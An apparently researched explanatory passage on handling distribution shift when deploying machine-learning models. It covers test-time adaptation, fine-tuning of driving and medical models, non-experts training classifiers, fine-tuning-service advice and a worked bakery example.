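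Over all 75 conditions, Tent gained 13.29 points and the new μ and σ alone gained 12.17, so most of the benefit came from the simpler method. Tent did worse than no adaptation in 6 conditions, and the simpler method did worse than no adaptation in 7. The original network was already right at least 90% of the time in these conditions, and the losses were small. Tent lost 1.14 points on slightly brightened photos, for example.

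Jhawar and Wang (2026) explain in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* that a mean calculated from a batch contains random error, so correcting for a shift smaller than a critical size adds more error than it removes. In their mathematical model, the critical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the number of inputs halves it. They also prove that unlabelled inputs may not contain enough information for any method to choose the right update.

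### Small batches, sorted inputs and long runs

Tent works best with large, mixed batches. If a camera sends one photo at a time, or a batch contains only photos of cats, the new μ and σ describe those photos rather than the general conditions. Suppose an internal value averages 8 for cats and 2 for cars, with an overall mean of 5. In a batch of cats, the recalculated mean is 8, so normalization removes the difference that distinguished cats from cars.

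The entropy updates can also fail when batch statistics aren't the problem. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on badly damaged photos from 1,000 categories, one photo at a time. Their network calculates μ and σ within each photo, so poor batch statistics can't explain the results. For the first column, they restored the original network before each new type of damage, and for the second, they ran it through all 15 types without a reset.

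| Method | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 1.3% |
| EATA, which skips uncertain inputs | 38.2% | 27.3% |
| ReCAP, from 2025 | 46.9% | 13.9% |
| OriTTA, the researchers' own method | 49.6% | 40.8% |

When the photos arrived sorted by category and the model was not reset, EATA's accuracy fell from 27.3% to 7.6%. Some methods also fail unpredictably. In 100 runs on foggy photos, ReCAP fell below 5% accuracy in 33, and two other recent methods did so in 62 and 66. A developer who tested one of these methods only once might have missed the failure. OriTTA never collapsed, but its own developers ran the comparison.

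Guha Majumdar and Saha, by contrast, found no collapse over 256 consecutive batches. Hwang and colleagues updated the network after every photo, for 750,000 updates without resets, and used harder photos with far more categories. The shorter test therefore doesn't show that Tent would be safe in a product that runs for months.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a method that decides when to reset a network and which parts of it to reset. With four inputs per batch, resets at fixed intervals raised accuracy only from 16.9% to 17.9%, while the new method raised it to 25.6%. With two per batch, even the new method reached only 6.5%. The paper suggests saving up inputs to form a larger batch, so the first ones get no benefit.

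Some newer methods are more stable in their developers' tests. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes one that didn't collapse in any of three runs dominated throughout by the same 50 categories, even with two photos per batch. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) describes another, for models whose parameters the developer can't change. It scored 62.6% in the standard test, 61.8% with unbalanced categories and 61.5% without resets.

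Results from medicine are less encouraging. Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, applied three methods to models that read electrical activity from the brain. The methods often made the models worse, especially Tent and the other method that updates the network by gradients. Only the third, T3A, had an average gain in all three groups of tests. It leaves the network unchanged and replaces the stored template for each class with an average of recent live inputs assigned to that class. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, compared 20 ways of adapting models that outline organs and tumours in seven kinds of medical image. No type of method was best in every case, and several did much worse when the hospital or device changed substantially.

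Developers who process large, mixed batches can reasonably try recalculating μ and σ. Methods that keep changing the network need expert supervision, resets and some labelled live inputs to show whether accuracy is falling. Without labels, even choosing a method and its settings is difficult, and researchers are still developing ways to do it (for example, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*).

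### Fine-tuning a driving model on local data

Labelled examples from deployment contain both the new inputs and the new correct answers, so fine-tuning on them can address any type of shift. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the examples don't test. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in models that plan a car's path from camera images.

The researchers first compared two public versions of the same network, TransFuser, one trained in a driving simulator and the other on real drives. They gave both versions real images from four cities, then darkened or compressed the images and measured how far the planned path moved. The simulator-trained version reacted 1.5 to 4.9 times as strongly, and its plans changed 8.6 to 10.3 times as much from one image to the next.

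The team then fine-tuned the simulator-trained version to imitate human drivers in the target cities. Fine-tuning on 20,000 images cut the distance between its planned path and the driver's actual path from 8.0 to 1.4 metres. It also closed three quarters of the gap in steadiness between the two versions.

But the model became more sensitive to poor images. After fine-tuning on 1,000 images, it reacted 2.4 times as strongly to darkening and 3.4 times as strongly to compression as it had before. After 20,000 images, both reactions were still stronger than before fine-tuning. A common remedy, which trains the last layer first and then the whole network, increased the reactions after 1,000 images by a further factor of 1.6 to 2. A developer who measured only the distance from the driver's path would have seen steady improvement and missed the added sensitivity.

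A second model, ReCogDrive, which includes a language model, seemed to become more robust. The table shows each measurement as a multiple of its value before fine-tuning. The researchers measured reliance on the camera by replacing the image with plain grey and recording how much the plan changed.

| Training images | Error, all images | Error on turns | Reaction to darkening | Reaction to a grey image |
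|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.50 | 0.705 |
| 5,000 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.526 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.473 |

The model reacted less to darkening partly because it relied less on the camera, which is not an improvement in a car. Chance differences between training runs could explain grey-image values down to 0.709, so the first value is borderline and the other two are too low to be explained this way. With only 1,000 images, the model also became 15% worse on turns, although its overall error fell.

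Fine-tuning can't restore information that the camera doesn't capture. Huang and colleagues cropped the images given to ReCogDrive, a driving model, and fine-tuned it on the narrower view by training its output layers and small components added to the parts that process images and language. Fine-tuning removed 88–90% of the error that cropping added on turns when the crop kept 60% of the width and height, but 76% when it kept 30%. Fine-tuning also doesn't help when a model takes too long to respond, and the adapted version of ReCogDrive was 13% slower.

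The final test used a real car on a 143-metre route. Before fine-tuning, a three-camera relative of TransFuser completed all five trips. The team then fine-tuned it on 2,667 local examples. Its error on held-out examples fell, but it drifted out of its lane on both trips. A possible reason is that a person was keeping the car in its lane when the held-out images were recorded. When the model drives, a small steering error changes the next image, and the training data may contain few examples of how to recover. Two trips with one car are too few to show how common this is, but they show that a better held-out score isn't enough to justify releasing a model that controls a vehicle.

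### How many examples, and which part of the model

The number of examples needed to adapt a model depends on what it can already do. In *FlowEval*, Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned robot models with 50, 150 or 500 demonstrations for each of 17 tasks. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well each model's predictions matched successful demonstrations. This measurement was related to how much the success rate rose with more data, so it may help a team decide how much to collect, although it works only for models trained with a particular method. More data didn't always help. With 500 demonstrations, 29.4% of one model's training runs collapsed, and the researchers excluded those runs from their analysis.

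Changing less of the model can preserve more of its other abilities. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) found that which part needs to change depends on the shift. A new appearance mainly required changes to the part that processes images, and new wording to the part that processes language. They used ten unlabelled observations to estimate where changes were needed, then trained small added components there.

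When a robot arm had to follow reworded instructions, this selective method succeeded in 21 of 30 trials and fine-tuning the whole model succeeded in 22. In five other scenes not used in training, the selective method succeeded in 11 to 23 of 30 trials and full fine-tuning in 2 to 11. Testing only on the reworded instructions would not have revealed this difference.

Online services make it easy to start fine-tuning a model without an expert. Evaluating the result takes more work, because the developer needs held-out examples from the deployment conditions, examples from the old conditions, and examples of the rare cases that matter most, such as turns. Mixing older examples into the new training data can help the model keep its earlier abilities.

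### Choosing among models with a few labelled patients

A hospital with several pretrained models but only a few patients with known outcomes has to decide which model to use and how much of it to change. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAdapt*, studied this choice for models that predict complications from heart signals and other monitor readings. They had one general model and three specialised for different kinds of deterioration. They could adapt each by training only a new final layer, a small set of added parameters, the last few layers or the whole network.

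With so few patients, fitting every combination on some of them, testing it on the others and picking the highest score can be worse than always using the same reasonable combination. Suppose only four patients had the complication. The AUC is then the average, over those four, of the share of patients without it whom the model ranks lower. Chance can easily move one of the four from the top of the ranking to the middle, which cuts that patient's share from 1 to 0.5 and lowers the AUC by 0.125.

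AutoAdapt therefore starts from a default chosen in advance and moves away from it only as far as the evidence allows:

final weights = ρ · weights from the comparison + (1 − ρ) · default

The weights determine how much each fitted model contributes to the prediction. The factor ρ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the number of patients with the complication, the estimated probability that the new combination beats the default, and whether the advantage remains when the software leaves out one of those patients. In one test, AutoAdapt always kept the default when only one patient had the complication. With four or more such patients, it did better than both fixed methods in the comparison.

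With 32 patients who had the complication and 32 who didn't, AutoAdapt reached an average AUC of 0.701 on six tasks, compared with 0.655 for fine-tuning the whole network and 0.548 for training only a new final layer. On a second dataset, with one to six positive patients per task, it reached 0.877, compared with 0.585 for the best alternative. This large advantage should be treated with caution because the team used both datasets while developing the method. A new hospital would need to confirm it on patients whose data weren't used to choose the method.

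The rule of keeping a default until there is enough evidence to change it is simple enough for a developer to adopt without the rest of the system. But in a hospital, a clinician and a statistician should decide how much evidence is enough, since a model can have a good AUC and still miss patients at the threshold the staff use.

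## What developers without machine-learning training can do

Many people who build products on machine-learning models have no statistician to consult. In *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers better models "without needing deep machine learning expertise". Such services handle the mathematics of training, but the developer still chooses the training examples, the tests and the finished product's prompt, and each choice can introduce a mismatch.

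### How non-experts train and test a classifier

In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) asked 100 online workers to train an image classifier with their phones. About half of them had never heard of machine learning or didn't know what it does. Each person chose three similar household products, such as three jars of spice, and took 30 training photos of each. The software retrained the last layer of an existing network on these photos, and the person tested it with 15 new ones. The researchers asked for a classifier that works "anywhere, anytime, for anyone" and offered extra pay for a robust one.

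Most participants varied their training photos to some extent: 65 changed the distance, 63 the viewpoint, 39 the background and 19 the lighting. Only 11 varied all four, and 23 varied nothing. Five of those 23 said consistency was important, and one kept the photos consistent "so they looked similar".

Training photos should be consistent with the photos the classifier will receive in use, so if those will vary, the training photos should vary too. Thirty nearly identical photos of a jar on a stove contain little more information than one, and the classifier may learn to recognise the stove instead of the jar. When the classifier confused curry with cumin, one participant suspected that this was because the black stove behind the curry looked like the cumin jar's black cap.

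The participants' test photos were even less varied than their training photos. Thirty people didn't vary their test photos at all, while only 21 changed the background and 6 changed the lighting. When Hong and colleagues asked what people would do differently next time, 22 answered "nothing" or something similar. Their classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.981 on their own test photos, which may have been because the classifiers were good or because the tests were easy. The researchers couldn't test all the classifiers on the same photos because everyone had chosen different products.

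All participants then trained a second classifier and were offered a larger bonus for improvement, but the average score hardly changed (0.746 the first time and 0.749 the second). Fewer people varied the background than before. Hong and colleagues suspect that participants were trying to make their training photos resemble their test photos. That can raise a score without making the classifier any better on photos that other people take in other places.

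Letting another person try a classifier can expose this kind of problem. In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues, 2021), 14 children aged 7 to 13 trained classifiers to recognise origami using Google's Teachable Machine, which runs in a web browser and requires no programming. When the children exchanged classifiers and held up the same origami, the classifiers often failed because they had partly learned their owners' faces. One had learned the colourful shirt of a child who was in the background during training. Three children believed that waving the origami helped, and their classifiers worked in their own tests but had problems in front of the group.

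Some fixes created a different problem. One boy held a sticker so close to the camera that no background was visible. Faces no longer caused errors, but his classifier now recognised only colours, not shapes.

The study had no comparison group, and adults pointed out some of the causes to the children. The study shows that an exchange can reveal a mismatch, but not that exchanges are more reliable than other tests. Still, it takes almost no effort for a developer to give a product to someone else to try in another place before launch.

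### Fine-tuning language models

Recent studies of beginners and language models address narrower questions. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), first-year computing students in Finland trained and fine-tuned small language models in a browser before they had any lessons on the subject. The study examined how the students explained strange output, not whether their models worked under new conditions.

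*Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (2025) describes a project that fine-tuned a GPT model to make guidance on heritage sites easier to read. The team randomly drew 150 excerpts of about 250–300 words from one collection of documents and trained the model on 80% of them. Random selection prevents a team from picking only easy passages. The other 30 excerpts are a fair test of how well the model handles similar passages, but not of how well it would handle a whole document or another type of text.

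Questions on developer forums suggest that the system prompt causes particular confusion. In *Do the system messages in GPT 3.5 Turbo fine-tuning need to be the same for all entries?*, someone who had read many articles still found the answer unclear. In *"System" message after fine-tuning*, a developer asks whether a fine-tuned model still needs the long instructions from its training examples. One reply is that they aren't always required but improve the results, and another is that leaving them out entirely would produce nonsense. Either reply can be right, because in the Llama 2 experiments with five templates, changing the template lowered performance by anywhere from less than 1 to about 28 percentage points.

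The prompt can also change gradually after launch. *Will changing system prompts in fine-tuning mess things up?* (Kayla, 2025) describes a model trained with a general system prompt. The live application added details about each conversation. These additions grew longer, and the model sometimes failed to recall them. The length alone may have caused these failures. The developer was considering training on examples with the same kind of details, which would at least remove the mismatch as a possible cause.

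### Information that gets lost between teams

Professionals make wrong assumptions about models too. For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) interviewed 20 people who build or run such systems and collected 140 cases in which a wrong assumption had caused a problem. These cases stemmed from 232 pieces of information that one group had not passed on to another. Of these, 36% concerned the trained model, 16% the computing environment and 15% the model's purpose. Most of the rest concerned various kinds of data.

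Within the largest group, the most common gaps were missing test cases and missing specifications, at 17% each. One software engineer never received a description of the model's components or "some reasonable test we could run against them". Of the gaps about training data, 62% concerned how the data scientists had prepared it. An operations worker described prototypes that received their data through a complicated pipeline. After deployment the data came straight from sensors, so somebody had to rebuild the pipeline, which left many opportunities for error.

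The researchers interviewed their own contacts and counted only problems that better communication could have prevented, so the study doesn't show what share of all failures has this cause. But someone who downloads a model is in the same position as that software engineer and usually can't question the people who trained it.

Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb (2025), in *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses*, studied mistakes in using ready-made cloud services. They found 290 examples of 20 types of misuse in 87 open-source projects and then surveyed 50 practitioners. Three of the types relate directly to mismatch. The table shows how often respondents who considered a practice a misuse had encountered it.

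| Misuse | In most projects | In some projects |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring differences in data format between training, testing and live use | 18% | 64% |
| Replacing a live model without keeping the old version | 18% | 66% |
| Not monitoring for data drift | 26% | 58% |

In the survey, 58% of respondents named a poor understanding of what the services can do as a reason for misuse in general, and 50% named missing documentation. About two thirds of the respondents were machine-learning engineers or data scientists, so the survey provides little information about beginners. People with more experience reported more misuse for nine of the 20 types. They may work on more complicated projects, or they may notice mistakes that beginners overlook.

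### Calling a hosted model

A developer who only sends requests to a hosted model can't change its training or preprocessing. They can still keep the model version and prompt unchanged, and test both on real requests.

Developers can fix the model version by using a dated name such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 instead of one such as chatgpt-image-latest. This prevents a provider's next release from changing the product unnoticed, but providers eventually retire every version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. A program can look up the shutdown date.

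Developers should store the prompt with the application's code, so that each change is recorded. OpenAI now recommends this too, because it has scheduled its own service for stored prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026.

OpenAI advises developers who are changing models to run representative requests on both and compare the results. A hundred real requests with checked answers are enough for a useful comparison if the developer looks at individual requests as well as the totals. For example, both models might answer the same 74 requests correctly and fail on the same 6. If the new model corrects 6 of the old one's mistakes but makes 14 new ones, accuracy falls from 88% to 80%. That drop could be due to chance, because even if the models were equally good, the 20 requests on which they differ would split at least this unevenly about 12% of the time. But the 14 new failures may have something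 in common, such as long messages or questions about refunds.

Providers sometimes change a service without announcing it, so the developer should repeat the test regularly. The developer should also repeat it after using a coding assistant to move a project to a newer model, as OpenAI suggests doing with its assistant, Codex. The new code may run without an error but send the model a different prompt.

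### Using a fine-tuning service

OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can train new models only until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which for GPT-4.1 happens on 14 January 2027. Google still offers fine-tuning, which became generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. AWS offers it for its own Nova 2 models.

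A provider can shut down a fine-tuned model before a replacement is ready. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a developer whose live product ran on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro expected that model to shut down in June 2026, but couldn't yet fine-tune any Gemini 3 model. The training examples and test file are worth keeping carefully because they can outlast the model.

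The three providers give similar instructions about the input. AWS's *Preparing data for SFT on Amazon Nova 2* recommends using "the same system prompt during both training and inference for best results". Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* states that examples "should match your expected production traffic". If the examples contain the headings "question:" and "context:", live requests need the same headings in the same order. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* advises developers to find the best-performing prompt before fine-tuning and include it in every example, even though shortening it would save money.

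The providers differ more on how many examples to use. OpenAI suggests starting with 50 and Google with 100, while AWS recommends at least 200 for each task. All three consider the quality of the examples more important than the number.

A safety instruction may be an exception to the rule that prompts should be identical in training and use. Lyu and colleagues found that a model kept more of its refusals when the safety instruction was left out of training and added only in use. A developer could follow the providers' advice for task instructions, add the safety instruction only in the live product, and test both accuracy and refusals.

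OpenAI also warns about proportions. If 60% of the training answers are "I cannot answer this" but only 5% of live answers should be, the model will probably refuse too often. This could happen to a support assistant if the team collects its training examples mainly from difficult cases. The arithmetic of label shift gives an idea of the possible effect:

odds of a refusal in training = 60 / 40 = 1.5

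odds of a refusal in use = 5 / 95 = 0.053

The training data overstate the odds of a refusal by a factor of 28.5. If a question should get a refusal with a probability of 10%, the correct odds are 0.111. Multiplying these by 28.5 gives odds of 3.17, or a probability of 76%. This assumes that the model fully adopts the proportions in its examples, which may not happen in a short fine-tuning run.

The user messages should come from the product's real users where possible. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* calls for examples "as realistic as possible" and suggests historical or logged data. AWS's *Prepare data for Amazon Nova models* describes how to use logs of earlier live requests directly for reinforcement fine-tuning. A new product has no logs, but a few colleagues or customers can type requests into a prototype.

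OpenAI's guide recommends that developers set aside part of the dataset they collected for training and use it for the final check, but this test can't reveal a mismatch between that dataset and live requests. A developer with several months of logs can train on the earlier months and test on the last one, so that the test at least includes recent changes in what people ask.

AI agents that prepare training data need a similar instruction. *AutoTrainess* (2026), a system in which an agent trains other models, tells the agent to match a benchmark's real interface before adding more general data. That makes sense if the benchmark is the goal, but an agent preparing data for a support assistant should match the assistant's live requests, which somebody must supply.

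### Integrating a downloaded model

A developer who runs a downloaded model also controls the preprocessing, and so can get it wrong. The safest choice is to use the preprocessing code that comes with the model, such as the image processor for a vision model or the tokenizer and chat template for a language model.

A replay test compares the finished product's output with the publisher's results for the same inputs. If the publisher supplies sample inputs with expected outputs, the developer can run these first. If not, the developer can quickly make some by running ten inputs through the publisher's demonstration program and saving the results. The inputs should include awkward cases, such as a photo in portrait format, a very dark photo, a message with accented letters and a message that ends in a line break.

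The test is worth repeating after every software update and after any conversion that makes the model smaller. It is particularly useful if a coding assistant wrote the integration, because the developer may not know the code well enough to spot a wrong conversion by reading it. The test must use the publisher's code as its reference, not code written by the same assistant.

### An example: recognising bread rolls

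Suppose a bakery sells about 300 bread rolls a day, one per sale. The rolls come in ten kinds and have no barcodes, so the owner wants a camera above the till to recognise them. A developer builds the system with a no-code tool.

**Collecting photos.** Using the till's own camera, the developer takes ten photos of each kind of roll every day for six days. Some photos are taken in the early morning and some after dark. Different employees hold the rolls, and some rolls lie in open paper bags. An extra category, "something else", contains photos of cakes, hands and the empty counter. The developer trains the model on photos from the first five days and tests it on those from the sixth, because a random split would put almost identical photos of the same roll in both the training and test sets. The model correctly classifies 97 of the sixth day's 100 photos of rolls.

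To check the software, the developer runs twenty saved photos through both the training tool and the till's program. Both should give the same answers with nearly the same confidence.

For six working days, cashiers keep entering every roll by hand while the model makes predictions that nobody sees. The cashiers' entries label all 1,800 sales, but some may be wrong because a cashier can press the button for a different roll with the same price. The developer therefore picks 100 of the photos at random and checks them by eye. The model is right on 84 of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 75% to 91% for its live accuracy. A fall from 97 to 84 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

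Of the 16 photos the model got wrong, 9 show rolls in closed bags and 4 show low afternoon sun on the counter. The developer adds more photos of both kinds from the same week to the training set and retrains the model. The developer used the 100 checked photos to decide what to add, so the next test needs new ones. The retrained model is right on 93 of 100 random photos from the following week.

**Passing doubtful cases to a person.** The developer compares the model's confidence with its mistakes on these photos.

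| Confidence | Photos | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 80 | 2 |
| Below 0.8 | 20 | 5 |

The till will enter a roll automatically if the confidence is at least 0.8 and otherwise ask the cashier. Cashiers then have to enter a fifth of the rolls, and 2.5% of the automatic entries are wrong. With only 80 photos, the true error rate could be almost 9%. The developer also chose the threshold after looking at these photos, which makes the result slightly too favourable. The screen therefore shows every automatic entry so that the cashier or the customer can correct it.

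Each evening, the program calculates the share of rolls it passed to the cashier. If the usual share is 20%, chance variation among 300 sales will keep it between about 15% and 25% on most days, so the developer sets an alert at 30%. A camera knocked out of position or a new lamp above the counter could trigger it.

The alert would miss a new kind of roll that the model labels as an old one with high confidence, so the bakery needs a rule that cashiers enter new products by hand until the model has been trained on them. Someone also checks 25 random photos a week, or about 100 a month, including photos of rolls that the till entered automatically.

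### When to ask an expert

A developer should involve a specialist before launch if an error could injure someone or wrongly deny them a loan, a job or medical treatment. They should also involve one if nobody will know for months whether the model was right, because estimates of its accuracy made without the correct answers depend on assumptions that are hard to check. A product that keeps changing its model during use, as in test-time adaptation, also needs someone who can recognise when the model has collapsed and gives nearly every input the same answer.

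In other cases a developer can start alone and ask for help if the live score is low and the mistakes have no visible pattern. The 16 mistakes at the bakery were easy to sort, but if they had been spread evenly over all kinds of rolls and all times of day, more photos might not have helped. The right expert isn't always a machine-learning specialist, since deciding whether a diagnosis has changed its meaning, for example, requires a doctor.

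Few of the measures in this section have evidence from non-experts behind them.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Train again after testing the model oneself | 100 adults, no average improvement |
| Let someone else test the model | 14 children, no comparison group |
| Use the same prompt in training and in use | Specialists' experiments and providers' advice |
| Run a replay test | Specialists' experiments |
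| Check 100 random live cases | Statistical theory |
| Pass doubtful cases to a person | Specialists' experiments |

A method that works for specialists can fail when a beginner applies it. Someone who believes that training photos should all look alike might also choose 100 similar live cases by hand, and the check would then miss the variation it is meant to cover. Instructions for beginners should therefore specify a way to draw the sample, such as letting the software pick the photos.

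### What platforms could do by default

A platform can prevent some mistakes even when the developer doesn't know about them. AWS's training jobs for Nova 2 stop with an error if a prompt contains certain reserved words, such as "Assistant:" or "System:", presumably because they resemble markers that separate messages. The error alerts the developer to a fault they might otherwise have missed.

Software could also add chat templates by default. *Chat Templates*, from Predibase, a company that fine-tunes open models for its customers, warns that using different formats in training and in use is very likely to give poor results. Predibase's software can add the right template to every training example, and the matching chat interface adds it to live requests. But the training option is off by default. Turning it on for everyone would also be risky, because examples that already contain the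 template would then have it twice. The software could check for the template's markers first and ask the developer only if it finds some.

A service that both trains and hosts a model has the training examples and the live requests in one place. It could save the system prompt used in training with the model and display a warning when a live request has a different one. A warning is better than a block because some developers change the prompt on purpose to keep a model safe. The service could also compare message length or the share of refusals between the training examples and live use. With the customer's permission, it could provide a random sample of live requests to check each month.

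No-code image tools could prompt users for test photos from another day, place or person before reporting a score. Hong and colleagues similarly recommend guiding people towards test examples that represent future use. Dwivedi and colleagues recommend that teachers plan time for exchanging models.

Warnings alone may not be enough. Amazon's older machine-learning service displays an alert when the training and evaluation data have different formats, but Ben Amor and colleagues include ignoring or disabling such alerts in their list of 20 misuses. Platforms could test whether each default helps by turning it on for a random half of new projects and comparing how well the finished models perform on live inputs.
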